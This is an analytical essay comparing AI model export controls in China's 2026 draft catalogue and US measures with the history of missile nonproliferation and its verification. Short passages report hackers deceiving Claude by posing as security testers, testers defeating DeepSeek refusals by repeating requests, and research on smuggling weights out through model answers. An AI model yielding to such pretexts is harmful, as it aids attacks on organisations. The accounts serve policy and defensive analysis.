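In the early nuclear age, the United States and the Soviet Union both guarded their bomb technology closely, though neither had promised the other anything. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 stopped Americans from sharing it even with Britain, which had helped to develop the first bombs. But Britain tested its own bomb in 1952. The United States loosened its law in 1954 so that it could supply reactors abroad, and the Soviet Union helped China's nuclear programme until 1959. National secrecy may have slowed the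 spread of the bomb, but each government relaxed it once it had a reason to help a friendly country.

### Announcement No. 48

China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) issued Announcement No. 48 jointly with the Ministry of Science and Technology on 16 October 2026. The announcement proposes adding 40 technologies to China's Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. The draft would ban exports of 14 and require a licence for the other 26.

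The catalogue covers know-how, not the products companies make with it. To export a restricted technology, a company normally applies to the ministry for permission to negotiate, and then for a licence once it has a contract. China has used the catalogue against American pressure before. In August 2020, while the Trump administration was pushing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, the two ministries added recommendation algorithms to the catalogue, which gave Beijing a say in any sale.

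The new entries are only a proposal. The public could comment until 15 November, and the entries take effect when the ministries publish a revised catalogue. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), an analysis of the draft, found neither an amended version nor a final catalogue on the ministry's website on 28 October, when comments were still open. An earlier draft on battery technology, from January 2025, took effect that July, and one from December 2022 took almost a year. The ministries may also change the thresholds in the October draft.

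One part of the announcement took effect the day it appeared. Until the revised catalogue takes effect, a company must register with the commerce ministry before it exports any of the 40 technologies, even if it had begun the export before 16 October. The duty applies when a company transfers ownership of a technology abroad or licenses it for use there, when a foreign party takes over the technology's owner, and in any other case the ministry specifies.

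The company must tell the ministry who will receive the technology, in which country, for what use and at roughly what price. The company decides for itself whether its technology is on the list. As Token Runner points out, registration is not a licence. The ministry therefore gets information without having to approve each export.

Two well-known developers complied within a week. On 22 October, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). The next day, MiniMax confirmed this for some of its models in a statement to the Hong Kong stock exchange. The claim about DeepSeek rests on the account's report. The form is awkward for open-weight models, because a developer that publishes a model cannot list everyone who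 will download it or say what they will use it for.

### Which models the draft would restrict

A large model would need an export licence if it met any one of three tests in the draft's annex, which Token Runner quotes:

- its developer used at least 10^26 computing operations to train it
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, the learned numbers that make up its weights
- it ranks among the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export

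The figure of 10^26 operations also appears in the American rule of January 2025 on exports of closed weights. The two governments reached the same number without negotiating it, which is the best evidence so far that national rules can overlap without an agreement. But the United States has said it will not enforce its rule, so for now the two rules match only in their text.

Parameters are easy to count but are a poor guide to danger, since a developer can use distillation to put many of a large model's abilities into a smaller one. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, well over the draft's limit. Science and Technology Daily's *Chinese Open-Source Large Model Reaches a New High in Parameters* (2026) called it the largest open-source model in the world. But the announcement excludes technology that is already public, so the new rules would probably not cover Kimi K3 itself,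 though they would apply to a successor of the same size.

The ranking test measures a model against its competitors. A model in tenth place needs a licence today but may not need one next month, after another company has released something better, even though its own abilities are unchanged. The MTCR's limits, by contrast, do not change when somebody builds a better missile. The ranking test also overlooks that a model in thirtieth place might be very good at one dangerous task. It is awkward for developers too, because they cannot be sure how a new model will rank until the public has tried it.

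The draft would also restrict other parts of the AI industry. One entry covers advanced agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Its thresholds are 20 steps in a task, 60 agents working at once and 200 tools. Other entries cover the design of AI chips at 14 nanometres or below, advanced chip packaging, and the technology for running clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips. These entries resemble the MTCR's ban on exporting production facilities because they concern the means of making more AI, but the Chinese draft would only require a licence to export them.

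### Cyber tools and state secrets

The entry closest to a nonproliferation rule is a ban on exporting AI-driven technology for generating and mutating malicious code. Mutation changes the code so that security software that recognises the old version misses the new one. Technology for AI-assisted discovery of vulnerabilities, the flaws through which attackers get into a system, would need only an export licence. That difference makes sense, because defenders have to find the same flaws to repair them.

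A ministry spokesperson explained the ban in an interview, CCTV News's *Commerce Ministry Spokesperson Answers Questions on Revising the Catalogue* (2026). The spokesperson said that attackers could use such tools against critical infrastructure, the defence industry and government networks, and that the tools could endanger both China and humanity as a whole if "non-state actors or malicious entities" obtained them. The view that rivals cooperate out of shared fear predicts this kind of rule, which names a dangerous ability and the third parties who must not have it.

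The ban's reach is unclear because the ministry did not say how much ability to write malicious code would make a general model a prohibited technology. A general model that programs well can usually write such code, unless its developer has trained it to refuse. If a little ability were enough, China would have to ban exports of most of its strongest models. It does not intend to do so, since the spokesperson said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. If the ban covered only tools built for attack, an attacker could use a general model instead.

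Other prohibited entries protect the Chinese state. One covers models that a company trains on China's "core data" and then offers as a service. Chinese law defines core data as information that concerns national security, the backbone of the economy or other vital public interests. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would also ban exports of AI agents that serve critical infrastructure, national defence and core government work. Foreigners who obtained such systems might extract secrets from them or learn how to attack the institutions that use them, so the concern here is foreign intelligence services at least as much as criminals.

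The draft would also ban exports of certain technology for handling disease-causing microbes. The spokesperson called this a safeguard for China's biosecurity and for everyone's health. The ban matters for AI because a group that used a model to design a pathogen would still need laboratory techniques to make it.

### What China would leave open

The ministry's main test is whether a restricted technology moves from China to another country, so a company that installs a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers is exporting it and needs a licence. If the company uses its own cloud abroad, where it keeps more control, it could get the licence automatically.

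Under the ministry's interpretation, a company does not export a restricted model if foreigners use it through an API, an app, a website or subscription software. This makes commercial sense because the customer pays for each use, but it does little to keep dangerous abilities from third parties. A criminal group can use the model's answers to help with a cyberattack without having its weights. The developer can close the group's account if it notices, but these export rules would not require it to check for misuse.

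The ministry also excluded lightweight versions of restricted models that run on the user's own device. These are less capable than the full models, but the developer cannot cut off access once a user has a copy. The spokesperson offered these exclusions only for restricted models and did not say that companies may provide prohibited technology over the internet.

New open-weight models would need a licence but would receive it automatically. The spokesperson said such exports could go ahead almost as soon as the company reported them. Chinese companies would get the same treatment when they run their own data centres abroad, have chips made there, do joint research with foreign resources or help write international standards.

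The draft therefore gives its lightest licence to the exports that spread most widely. A model that anyone in the world can download needs only a report, even though a model on a single foreign company's servers may need a full review. The government does learn of a release beforehand, and could presumably end the automatic treatment for a model that worried it. It would have to act before publication, because the rules don't cover a model once it is public.

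The ministry also promised easier exports for members of the World AI Cooperation Organization when they share technology or help one another develop AI abilities. US missile sanctions law also favours members of the MTCR, but in return they must control their own exports. The ministry named no comparable duty for members of the Chinese organisation.

### From a court roundtable to a draft

The idea of grading models by risk was circulating in China before the ministry adopted a version of it. In May 2026 legal scholars proposed three tiers of control at the court-convened meeting where Gu Lingyun defended open weights. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* stresses that this proposal was unofficial. It adds that from June, officials held closed meetings with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on foreign access to the best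 Chinese models. The commerce ministry led the talks, and the state planning agency took part. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

In July, people involved in the talks said the ministry was considering limits on foreign downloads of model weights and on sending important training data abroad. Foreign customers could still use the models as a service, according to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*. Moonshot had released Kimi K3 a week earlier, and it beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on most benchmarks. A government has more reason to guard its companies' models when they are among the best in the world.

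By October the ministry had kept the exception for online services but largely dropped the idea of limiting downloads, since open releases would get automatic licences. The spokesperson said the ministry had listened to the main companies' views. Many of those companies depend on open weights to win users abroad, so they had good reason to oppose a limit. If their opposition is why the ministry retreated, commercial interests weakened the control that would have done most to limit the spread of Chinese models.

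The American order on Anthropic's models also came in June, but the ministry's account does not connect the two. The spokesperson said only that all major economies control such exports to some degree and that China had followed international practice. So China may have learned from American rules even if it was not responding to a particular one.

### The American order of June 2026

The US Commerce Department, which controls exports of civilian technology with military uses under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, required a licence for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Foreigners used both models over the internet, so the requirement applied to the route that China proposes to leave open. The order covered only those two models and did not set a threshold that other developers could apply to their own.

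The Shenzhen Business Development Promotion Centre's *Weekly Report on Trade Measures and Legal Services* (2026) listed the ban on foreign use in its issue of 22 June, but the Commerce Department had revoked the order by the issue of 6 July.

While the order was in force, it restricted the two models more tightly than any supplier regime would, because Anthropic responded by disabling them for everyone. A hospital in an allied country lost access, as did any criminal with an account. Under the MTCR, governments assess the particular buyer case by case, whereas the June order was based on whether the user was foreign, which is a poor guide to whether the user is dangerous.

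Foreign customers who lost access to the American models could turn to Chinese ones, which remained available online and for download. Two governments that act separately have no equivalent of the MTCR's no-undercut policy, so companies in either country can profit when the other restricts exports.

### Protection from whom?

The ministry says its draft is routine and aimed at no particular country. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) presents the draft as part of China's competition with Washington. The Chinese analysts Global Times consulted said China needed it to stop core technologies from leaving the country. The entries on malicious code and microbes support the ministry's claim that it fears misuse, but most of the others look more like protection for Chinese industry.

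The spokesperson's promise to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced suggests that the catalogue is meant to protect a lead, since there is no point in guarding what competitors already have. Removing old technologies would be a serious mistake in a list meant to stop weapons from spreading. The Scud was an old design when the MTCR's founders set their limits, but they deliberately included missiles like it because an old missile can still carry a nuclear warhead. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon will be just as dangerous when it is three years old, and it will be cheaper to run by then.

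The solar entries support the same conclusion. The ministry argued that advanced solar cells have uses in spacecraft and unmanned military equipment, but another entry covers the engineering of polysilicon plants that produce at least 30,000 tonnes a year on one line. Such a plant would be useful to a foreign competitor but not to terrorists.

Beijing probably wants to find out what is leaving the country and to have a legal means of stopping it later. If it mainly wanted to keep its models from American companies or terrorists, it would not automatically license developers to publish open models that both could download. The draft also lets companies keep, for now, the foreign business that earns them money and users.

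This matches the supplier in the invented example that held back only because its rival would copy the technology. Once the supplier can sell a model's answers over the internet and keep the weights at home, it loses most of its reason to refuse a customer. Distillation brings back some of the risk of copying, since a rival can learn from the answers, but the draft has no rule against distilling restricted models. Beijing would have found it hard to add one while its commerce ministry was defending distillation as a common technique.

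### What a shared list would need

Two national systems could substitute for a regime only if they covered the same items, the same routes and roughly the same buyers. The Chinese draft and the American measures of 2025 and 2026 overlap very little on these points.

| What a shared list would settle | China's October draft | American measures |
|---|---|---|
| Which models count | Training compute, size or world ranking | Training compute in the 2025 rule; two named models in the June 2026 order |
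| Sending weights to a foreign customer | Licence, sometimes automatic | Licence under the 2025 rule, which Washington does not enforce |
| Use through an API | Not an export for restricted models | Licence under the June order, revoked by 6 July |
| Publishing weights | Automatic licence for new models | The 2025 rule leaves open weights out |
| Which dangerous abilities count | Malicious code and the discovery of software flaws | None defined in either measure |
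| Which buyers get easier access | Members of China's AI organisation | A list of favoured countries in the 2025 rule |
| What happens when one side refuses a sale | Nothing | Nothing |

The only substantial overlap is that both sets of rules would require a license to send a foreign customer the closed weights of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Neither would have stopped a developer from publishing a dangerous model. Their rules on API access were nearly opposite, and each government treated a different group of countries more leniently.

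Although China was outside the MTCR, its 2002 missile regulations came much closer to a shared list, because Chinese officials could copy most of their list from the regime's Annex. No such document exists for AI. If the United States and a few other governments wrote a precise list of dangerous AI abilities, China might adopt much of it without joining anything, as it did with missiles. But China had promised Washington a missile control list before issuing one, so even that was not purely a national decision.

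Separate controls have advantages over a regime. A government can change its own rules in weeks, while changes to the MTCR need every member's consent. Each government can also guard against misuse without admitting that the other was right to ask for controls. Chinese officials who resented being asked to follow others' rules would have no such complaint about their own catalogue.

A national rule can also make a later agreement easier to carry out. In the missile trade, American officials were often unsure whether Beijing knew what its companies were selling. If AI developers register their exports honestly, the commerce ministry will know which company licensed which model, to whom and for what use. The ministry could not claim to be unaware of a registered export, although it has no obligation to share the records with Washington.

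But a government that has promised nothing can change its mind without breaking its word. Washington revoked its June order within weeks, and Beijing can remove any entry from its catalogue when the technology is no longer worth protecting. Neither has to warn the other or explain why. If one government held back its models because it expected the other to do the same, it would be relying on a policy that the other had adopted for different reasons.

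## Whether broken promises can be detected

A state that can break its promise unnoticed has little reason to keep it. Sceptics expect a rival to sign an agreement, go on exporting through companies whose actions it can disown, and keep whatever it received for signing.

Two witnesses made this argument about China at a Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing, published as *Chinese Missile Proliferation* (1998). Gordon Oehler, the recently retired head of the CIA's Nonproliferation Center, said that Chinese leaders had a very poor record of keeping their commitments to the United States and had resisted American efforts to check their compliance, citing national sovereignty. Gary Milhollin, director of the Wisconsin Project, said that China read its 1992 and 1994 promises so narrowly that they were practically meaningless. He opposed inviting China into the MTCR before a fairly long period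 of good behaviour, because members' companies could escape American sanctions even if they sold complete missiles.

Jesse Helms, the committee's chairman, also accused the Clinton administration of avoiding sanctions to protect American companies that launched satellites on Chinese rockets. If he was right, China could break its promises without facing sanctions, even when the United States knew about it.

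Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar argument about AI in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He doubted that an American-Chinese treaty on AI safety would hold, because each side would be tempted to race ahead and would fear that the other was about to. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the rivals to cooperate against terrorists, but they reject a treaty to halt AI development. They argue that without verification, each side would suspect the other of secret work and continue its own. These arguments concern building more powerful AI, where cheating might bring a decisive lead. Secretly supplying a third party brings a smaller reward, so it is less tempting, but it is also easier to hide.

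### How the United States watched for missile sales

American satellites could photograph missile launchers, canisters and factories. Intercepted messages and human sources helped analysts work out what the canisters held and who had sent them. In 1990, according to Oehler, American intelligence detected the transfer of a training version of the M-11 and its launch vehicle to Pakistan, which suggested that working missiles would follow.

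Parts and dual-use goods were much harder to track. Einhorn gave the example of chemical sales to Iran in testimony printed in the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee's *Proliferation* (1997). Before imposing sanctions, American officials had to identify the exporter and show both that the goods made a material contribution to a weapons programme and that the exporter knew this. But buyers often used front organisations or gave false certificates about who would use the goods, and a sale might pass through several intermediaries. An exporter could therefore say, sometimes truthfully, that it had not known its real customer.

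A nuclear case raised the same question about the Chinese government. In 1994 and 1995 a Chinese state company sent Pakistan 5,000 ring magnets, which stabilise the centrifuges that enrich uranium. Because the buyer was a laboratory working on nuclear weapons, the Wisconsin Project thinks the export was without doubt a knowing contribution to that work. Einhorn said that the United States had compelling information about the shipment but could not determine that China's central authorities had known of it in advance or approved it. Senator Ted Stevens told Einhorn he did not see how they could have been unaware of it.

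The United States imposed no sanctions over the magnets. But for three months it approved no loans for trade with China from the Export-Import Bank, a government lender, and in May 1996 China promised not to assist nuclear facilities outside international inspection. The United States considered its evidence too weak for a formal finding, but it still got a new promise because it had a response available that was milder than sanctions.

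China's earlier promises may have pushed its missile trade towards goods that were harder to detect. Oehler pointed out that components and production technology are easier to hide than complete missiles, and that a seller can claim the buyer wants them for a missile the MTCR does not restrict.

Even evidence of something as large as a factory can be disputed. Smith (1996), in *China Linked to Pakistani Plant*, reported that American intelligence officials believed Pakistan was secretly building a missile factory near Rawalpindi with Chinese blueprints and equipment. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, the agencies agreed that China was helping but disagreed about whether the factory would make some of the M-11 missile's main components or whole copies of it. China called an earlier report of the factory "entirely groundless".

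### The missiles in crates

The United States had much better evidence about the M-11 missiles themselves, but Kan notes that it took the government eight years to determine officially that China had sent them. Early in December 1992, within weeks of the delivery to Pakistan, American newspapers reported that analysts had spotted perhaps two dozen of the 34 missiles. Pakistan had reportedly just paid $83 million towards a contract signed in 1988. Some officials argued that China might have modified the missiles to keep them within the MTCR's limits.

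Most American intelligence agencies concluded right away that complete missiles had arrived, but the State Department's intelligence bureau took longer to persuade. Oehler said evidence accumulated for another year or two before all the agencies agreed that a transfer was highly likely. In the meantime, the United States imposed sanctions in August 1993, but only over missile parts.

By July 1995 most of the agencies reportedly believed that more than 30 M-11s were in storage crates at Sargodha Air Force Base in Pakistan. The Congressional Research Service lists the evidence as intercepted communications, reports from human sources and satellite photographs of the crates. No photograph showed a missile outside its crate, and both China and Pakistan denied any transfer.

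The same month, Helms's committee obtained a draft of the government's annual arms control report before the White House had reviewed it. The draft expressed concern about a "possible past transfer of M-11 missiles" and said the United States was urgently seeking to resolve the matter. After the review, the report mentioned only "M-11 related transfers" and said the United States was monitoring the situation. The change mattered because complete missiles would have required the heavier Category I sanctions, while the United States had already punished China for sending parts.

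In February 1996 John Deutch, the director of central intelligence, gave the Senate a list of recent Chinese sales that included M-11 missiles for Pakistan. That June Pressler (1996), a Republican senator and critic of the administration, told the Senate about a report in *The Washington Times*. Citing anonymous intelligence sources, the newspaper reported that intelligence agencies now believed the missiles were operational, and that State Department officials were trying to block this judgment to avoid sanctions. Pressler asked the Senate's intelligence committee to investigate.

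Milhollin said that by the autumn of 1996 the agencies had completed an "airtight" finding of fact about China's missile transfers to Pakistan. Government lawyers had also concluded that the United States could impose sanctions for attempting or conspiring to export missile goods, without proving delivery. The National Security Council should then have called a meeting to collect each agency's views on sanctions, but it never did.

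Oehler told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that by 1998 the agencies considered the transfer "virtually certain". He thought the administration would accept the evidence only if Pakistan took the missiles out of storage, for example to fire them or parade them through Karachi. The United States would also have to see at least two missiles, because one might be the training missile from 1990. Pakistan could therefore prevent a finding against China by keeping the missiles in storage.

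### Why Washington reached no finding

There are good reasons to require strong proof. A mistaken finding would punish companies for sales they had not made and make other governments less likely to believe the next accusation. Einhorn said officials could make a policy or intelligence judgment on a preponderance of information, but that legal sanctions required much greater certainty.

Oehler thought the administration had set the standard of evidence to suit its policy. No administration likes a law that imposes sanctions automatically, he said, because it leaves less room to negotiate. But the missile sanctions law applied only once an official had determined that a transfer had occurred, so officials who wanted to keep negotiating with China could say the evidence was not quite good enough. Intelligence analysts were discouraged to see their work dismissed. President Clinton said in April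 1998 that sanctions laws put enormous pressure on the executive branch "to fudge an evaluation of the facts".

Helms and Milhollin emphasised the satellite trade, which a Category I finding would have stopped. Joseph Biden, then the committee's senior Democrat, said that the administration also considered China's help in Korea, Cambodia and South Asia. Both probably mattered. The administration had weakened the 1993 sanctions to allow some satellite exports, and it was seeking China's help with North Korea's nuclear programme while the agencies were arguing about the M-11.

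The official finding came in November 2000, together with a waiver of the sanctions. The United States may have had more evidence by then, but the timing supports Oehler's explanation, because it confirmed the sale only when it no longer had to punish China for it.

Like a high standard of proof, the wording of a law can allow a government to avoid imposing sanctions. The United States acknowledged that China had sold Iran C-802 anti-ship missiles, and Einhorn said they posed a new threat to American forces. But the relevant law required sanctions only if the number and type of weapons were destabilising, and the administration decided they were not.

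### What detection is worth

In the invented example, a rival gains 3 by breaking its promise. If the other side catches half of all breaches and always responds, the rival must stand to lose more than 6 when caught to be deterred. If the other side catches only a tenth, the loss must be more than 30, which is far more than any payer would offer.

The M-11 case was different, because the United States was good at detecting complete missiles but reluctant to act on what it found. A government that catches nine breaches in ten but punishes only a tenth of those it catches will punish 9% of all breaches, so it must threaten a loss of more than 33 to deter them. A government that catches only a tenth of breaches but punishes every breach it catches could threaten slightly less. Greater willingness to act on the existing evidence would have done more to deter China than better satellites.

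Detection is easier when a deal takes many shipments, as missile deals often do because a missile programme needs parts and advice for years. In 2001, 12 shipments reportedly carried Shaheen missile parts to Pakistan. Suppose the gain of 3 comes from the whole deal and each shipment has a separate one-in-ten chance of discovery. The chance of catching at least one of the 12 is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%, so a threatened loss of just over 4 is enough to deter the seller. A model's weights can arrive in a single delivery, in which case the seller faces only one such risk and the threatened loss must again exceed 30.

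### An inspection in Saudi Arabia

Another way to detect a breach is to inspect what the buyer has received. In January 2014 *Newsweek* reported, citing an unnamed intelligence source, that the CIA had done this with the DF-21 missiles that Saudi Arabia reportedly bought from China in 2007. The DF-21 has both nuclear and conventional versions, so the United States accepted the purchase on condition that American experts could confirm that the missiles were not designed for nuclear warheads. The experts examined the missiles and approved them.

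The United States could make this check because Saudi Arabia depended on American protection and wanted American approval. Pakistan had much less reason to open its crates. The United States had suspended economic and military aid to Pakistan in 1990 because of its nuclear programme, and proof that Pakistan had complete M-11s could have brought new sanctions on both Pakistan and China.

The DF-21 is well above the limits in China's promise of November 2000 whatever warhead it carries, so the inspection also could not show that China had kept its word. If *Newsweek*'s account is correct, the United States knew of an apparent breach and let the sale go ahead once it was satisfied about its main concern. A single inspection also could not rule out that Saudi Arabia would modify the missiles later.

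### What inspections give away

Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that the need for inspection can prevent an arms control agreement. An inspection thorough enough to reveal cheating may also expose military secrets that would help the inspectors' government attack the inspected state. If every adequate inspection would expose such secrets, the two sides may fail to agree even though both would gain from an agreement. Coe and Vaynman find this problem in the dispute over Iraq's weapons after the 1991 Gulf War, in the great-power rivalry between the world wars, and in the Cold War.

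Iraq had reason to fear inspections. In the 1990s American intelligence used UN weapons inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq, and their targets included the forces that protected Saddam Hussein.

The problem is smaller when one side can count the other's weapons from a distance. Under their 1972 agreement on nuclear missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union counted each other's silos by satellite, without sending inspectors. Each already knew where most of the other's silos were, so counting them revealed little new information.

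A promise about exports may be no easier to check than a limit on a state's own weapons, because inspections can expose the secrets of both seller and buyer. A factory that makes missiles for export may also supply the seller's army, so inspectors looking for illegal exports could learn about the seller's own forces. At Sargodha, inspectors would have learned how many missiles Pakistan, the buyer, had and what condition they were in, which is information India would have wanted.

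AI developers have even more to lose from a search of their computers. An inspector looking for evidence of a secret transfer might see how a developer trains its models, find out which military agencies use them, or steal the weights. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) lists leaks of sensitive information among the risks of the verification it proposes.

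### Which AI transfers would be visible

When a developer publishes a model's weights, everyone can see it at once. Anyone could download and test Kimi K3 after Moonshot put its weights online in July 2026. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an American government body, published its own tests of several DeepSeek models, which it had run without access to the company's offices or computers. A promise not to publish models with certain abilities would therefore be the easiest to check, and checking it would expose few secrets. The two sides might still disagree about whether a model had a forbidden ability, and the injured side would learn of a breach only after others had begun to copy the weights.

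It may also be unclear who published a model. In March 2023 somebody posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model on an internet forum, though Meta was giving them only to approved researchers. A government that wanted to spread a model could arrange such a leak and call it theft. Its rival would then know what had been transferred but not whether the government had approved it, the same problem Einhorn faced over the ring magnets.

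Private transfers are the hardest to detect. At one byte each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would fill 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Satellite images would not reveal the transfer, so investigators would depend on intercepted messages, human sources or signs that the buyer was using the model.

A hidden mark in the weights can help trace a copy that surfaces. In January 2024 a Mistral model appeared online without the company's permission. Mistral's chief executive said an employee of an early customer had leaked it and that the copy had a watermark. But a buyer that keeps its copy private may never reveal the mark, and a developer that is breaking a promise has a strong incentive to leave it out.

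A developer that sells API access can see what its customers ask, so it has a better chance of noticing misuse than a missile maker does. A rival government normally cannot see these requests. Customers can also lie about who they are. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers, whom it believed to be working for the Chinese state, had used its Claude model in attacks on about 30 organisations. The hackers had told the model that they worked for a cybersecurity company and were testing defences, a lie that served the same purpose as the false certificates Einhorn described. Anthropic discovered the misuse by monitoring its own service.

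A rival could test a promise to screen customers by posing as a customer. In 2009 investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits the American government for Congress, used a front company and false identities to buy sensitive military and dual-use goods from American suppliers. American and Chinese officials could each try to open accounts with the other country's AI developers in the same way. These tests would show how often the screening failed while revealing few of a developer's secrets, but they would not identify dangerous customers who had already passed it.

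Even the developer may not notice that its model has been stolen. Roy Rinberg, Adam Karvonen and colleagues (2025) studied how a thief who controls a company's server could smuggle out a model's weights by hiding them in its ordinary answers. Their defence recalculates the answers and looks for ones that the model was unlikely to have given. In tests on a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, it slowed this kind of theft more than 200-fold.

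Such a defence helps an honest developer, but a company secretly selling its weights could switch it off. A government that discovers a theft may also prefer to keep it quiet, and the incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to in September 2026 does not require either government to report a theft.

### Methods for checking an AI agreement

Most research on verification concerns the training of new models. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to prevent the development of AI far more capable than humans. Their proposal would ban training runs above 10^24 computing operations, a hundredth of the threshold in China's October draft. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring.

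The coalition would find the AI chips that already exist, track new ones from the factory and monitor how their owners used them. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which come from a few suppliers. Intelligence agencies would look for hidden chips by studying supply records and electricity use, questioning whistleblowers and inspecting suspected sites. Supporters of the proposal acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it.

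Companies have begun to develop some of the tools. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built software that could show which country its chips were operating in. Installation would be optional, so the software could help an honest owner prove where its chips were but would not expose a smuggler who chose not to install it.

Chips that have already gone missing are a bigger problem. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024. The range is so wide that a coalition starting today could not be confident of finding them all.

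Methods for inspecting data centres are less developed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check how data centres use their chips. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on separate monitoring devices, and three on people, including whistleblowers. It warns that many of the necessary technologies do not exist yet or have not been tested against a determined attempt to defeat them.

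Using several methods at once would make cheating much riskier. If three independent checks each catch half of all breaches, together they catch seven in eight. In the invented example, the threatened loss needs to exceed only about 3.4, instead of 6 with a single check.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud, 2023) tests a way to check a developer's account of how it trained a model. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training, and an inspector can then repeat parts of the training to see whether the results match. The method caught many kinds of false account in experiments with small language models, but the inspector needs access to the training data, which a developer may refuse to show a rival.

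Testing by trusted parties is further along. Since 2024, American and British government institutes have tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release, with the companies' consent. The United States and China have no comparable public arrangement. If they exchange testing methods, as Bessent said he expected, they might at least agree on how to recognise a dangerous ability, much as the 1994 phrase "inherently capable" settled how to measure a missile's range and payload. But testing a model's abilities does not reveal who has a copy of it.

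Checks on training would also miss most transfers, because a third party that receives finished weights does not need to train anything. Under Scher and colleagues' plan, monitors would first check whether chips were training a new model or running an existing one. The plan would still let people use existing AI, so a buyer running a secretly supplied model might look like any other user unless the monitors could tell which model was running.

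Investigators can sometimes identify a model by its answers. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin compared answers from 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models with answers from the weights that Meta had published. Eleven of the services gave detectably different answers, which suggested that they had altered the models. Investigators could use a similar test to find out whether a company abroad was offering a model it should not have. But they would need the original weights, which a rival would be reluctant to share, and they could not test a model that its owner kept offline.

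Human sources would therefore matter even more for private transfers of AI than they did for the M-11s, which satellites could photograph in their crates. An employee might report a secret transfer to the developer's own government, but this would be useless if that government had approved it. An employee who reported it to the rival could be prosecuted for espionage.

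## Whether an AI model can be controlled as a missile can

Even if two rivals keep a promise to withhold a technology from third parties, those parties may get it from another supplier, obtain a leaked copy, or learn to make their own. Missile controls delayed several programmes despite all three problems. An AI model is much easier to copy than a missile, and the cost of matching it falls much faster, so the same restraint would delay its spread for less time.

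### Comparing models with missiles

Each missile costs money to manufacture. Saudi Arabia reportedly paid close to $3 billion for 36 DF-3s, or about $80 million per missile, including its share of the bases and training. The first copy of a frontier model is also expensive, because a developer needs thousands of advanced chips to train it, but each additional copy costs little more than the drive that stores it.

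A model's weights are more like a missile factory than a missile, because anyone who has them can copy them, alter them and pass them on. The MTCR's members prohibit exports of factories for Category I missiles, but a developer that publishes its model's weights gives everyone the equivalent of such a factory.

But weights are useless without chips to run them on, and chips are scarce in most countries. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, which leaves about 18% for all other countries. A small group that downloads a powerful model can run only a few copies, though that may be enough to help design a pathogen.

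| Feature | Complete missiles | Model weights | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Factories, test sites and special materials | A large data centre, for the first copy only | A handful of very advanced factories |
| Suppliers | Few in 1987, more now | More than a dozen Chinese developers, several American ones and a few elsewhere | A few companies |
| Cost of another copy | Often millions of dollars | Almost nothing | Tens of thousands of dollars |
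| Civilian use | Little, apart from space launch | Most use is civilian | Most use is civilian |
| Recall | Possible if the owner agrees to destroy them | Impossible once public | Difficult |
| Obsolescence | Decades | Months at the frontier, but old abilities remain | A few years |

Governments have sometimes reversed the spread of missiles. Spector reports that Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia eliminated Category I missiles in the 1990s and early 2000s. Libya agreed to do the same in 2003 but did not finish until after Muammar Gaddafi's fall in 2011. Inspectors can count missiles and watch their owner destroy them, but nobody can find every copy of a published AI model.

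The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that a developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and that users can remove its safeguards. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of the institute's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. A developer that sells only API access can still monitor users, ban them and withdraw the model, so in this respect a closed model is easier to control than a missile.

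### The theory of dual-use technology

Almost every weapon shares some technology with civilian goods, yet governments have limited some weapons and not others. Jane Vaynman, who developed the theory of superpower collusion with Andrew Coe, studied this problem with Tristan Volpe of the Naval Postgraduate School. Their 2023 paper, *Dual Use Deception*, argues that the prospects for an agreement depend on two properties of the technology.

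Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a military use from a civilian one. If the two look alike, inspectors have to examine the technology closely to catch a violation. Integration is how deeply the technology is embedded in the civilian economy and in other military activities. If it is used everywhere, inspectors will see much more than what they came to check, so the inspected state will worry about espionage.

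| | Little integration | Deep integration |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Agreement is easiest, because inspectors need to see little and would learn little else | Agreement is possible if states can monitor from a distance |
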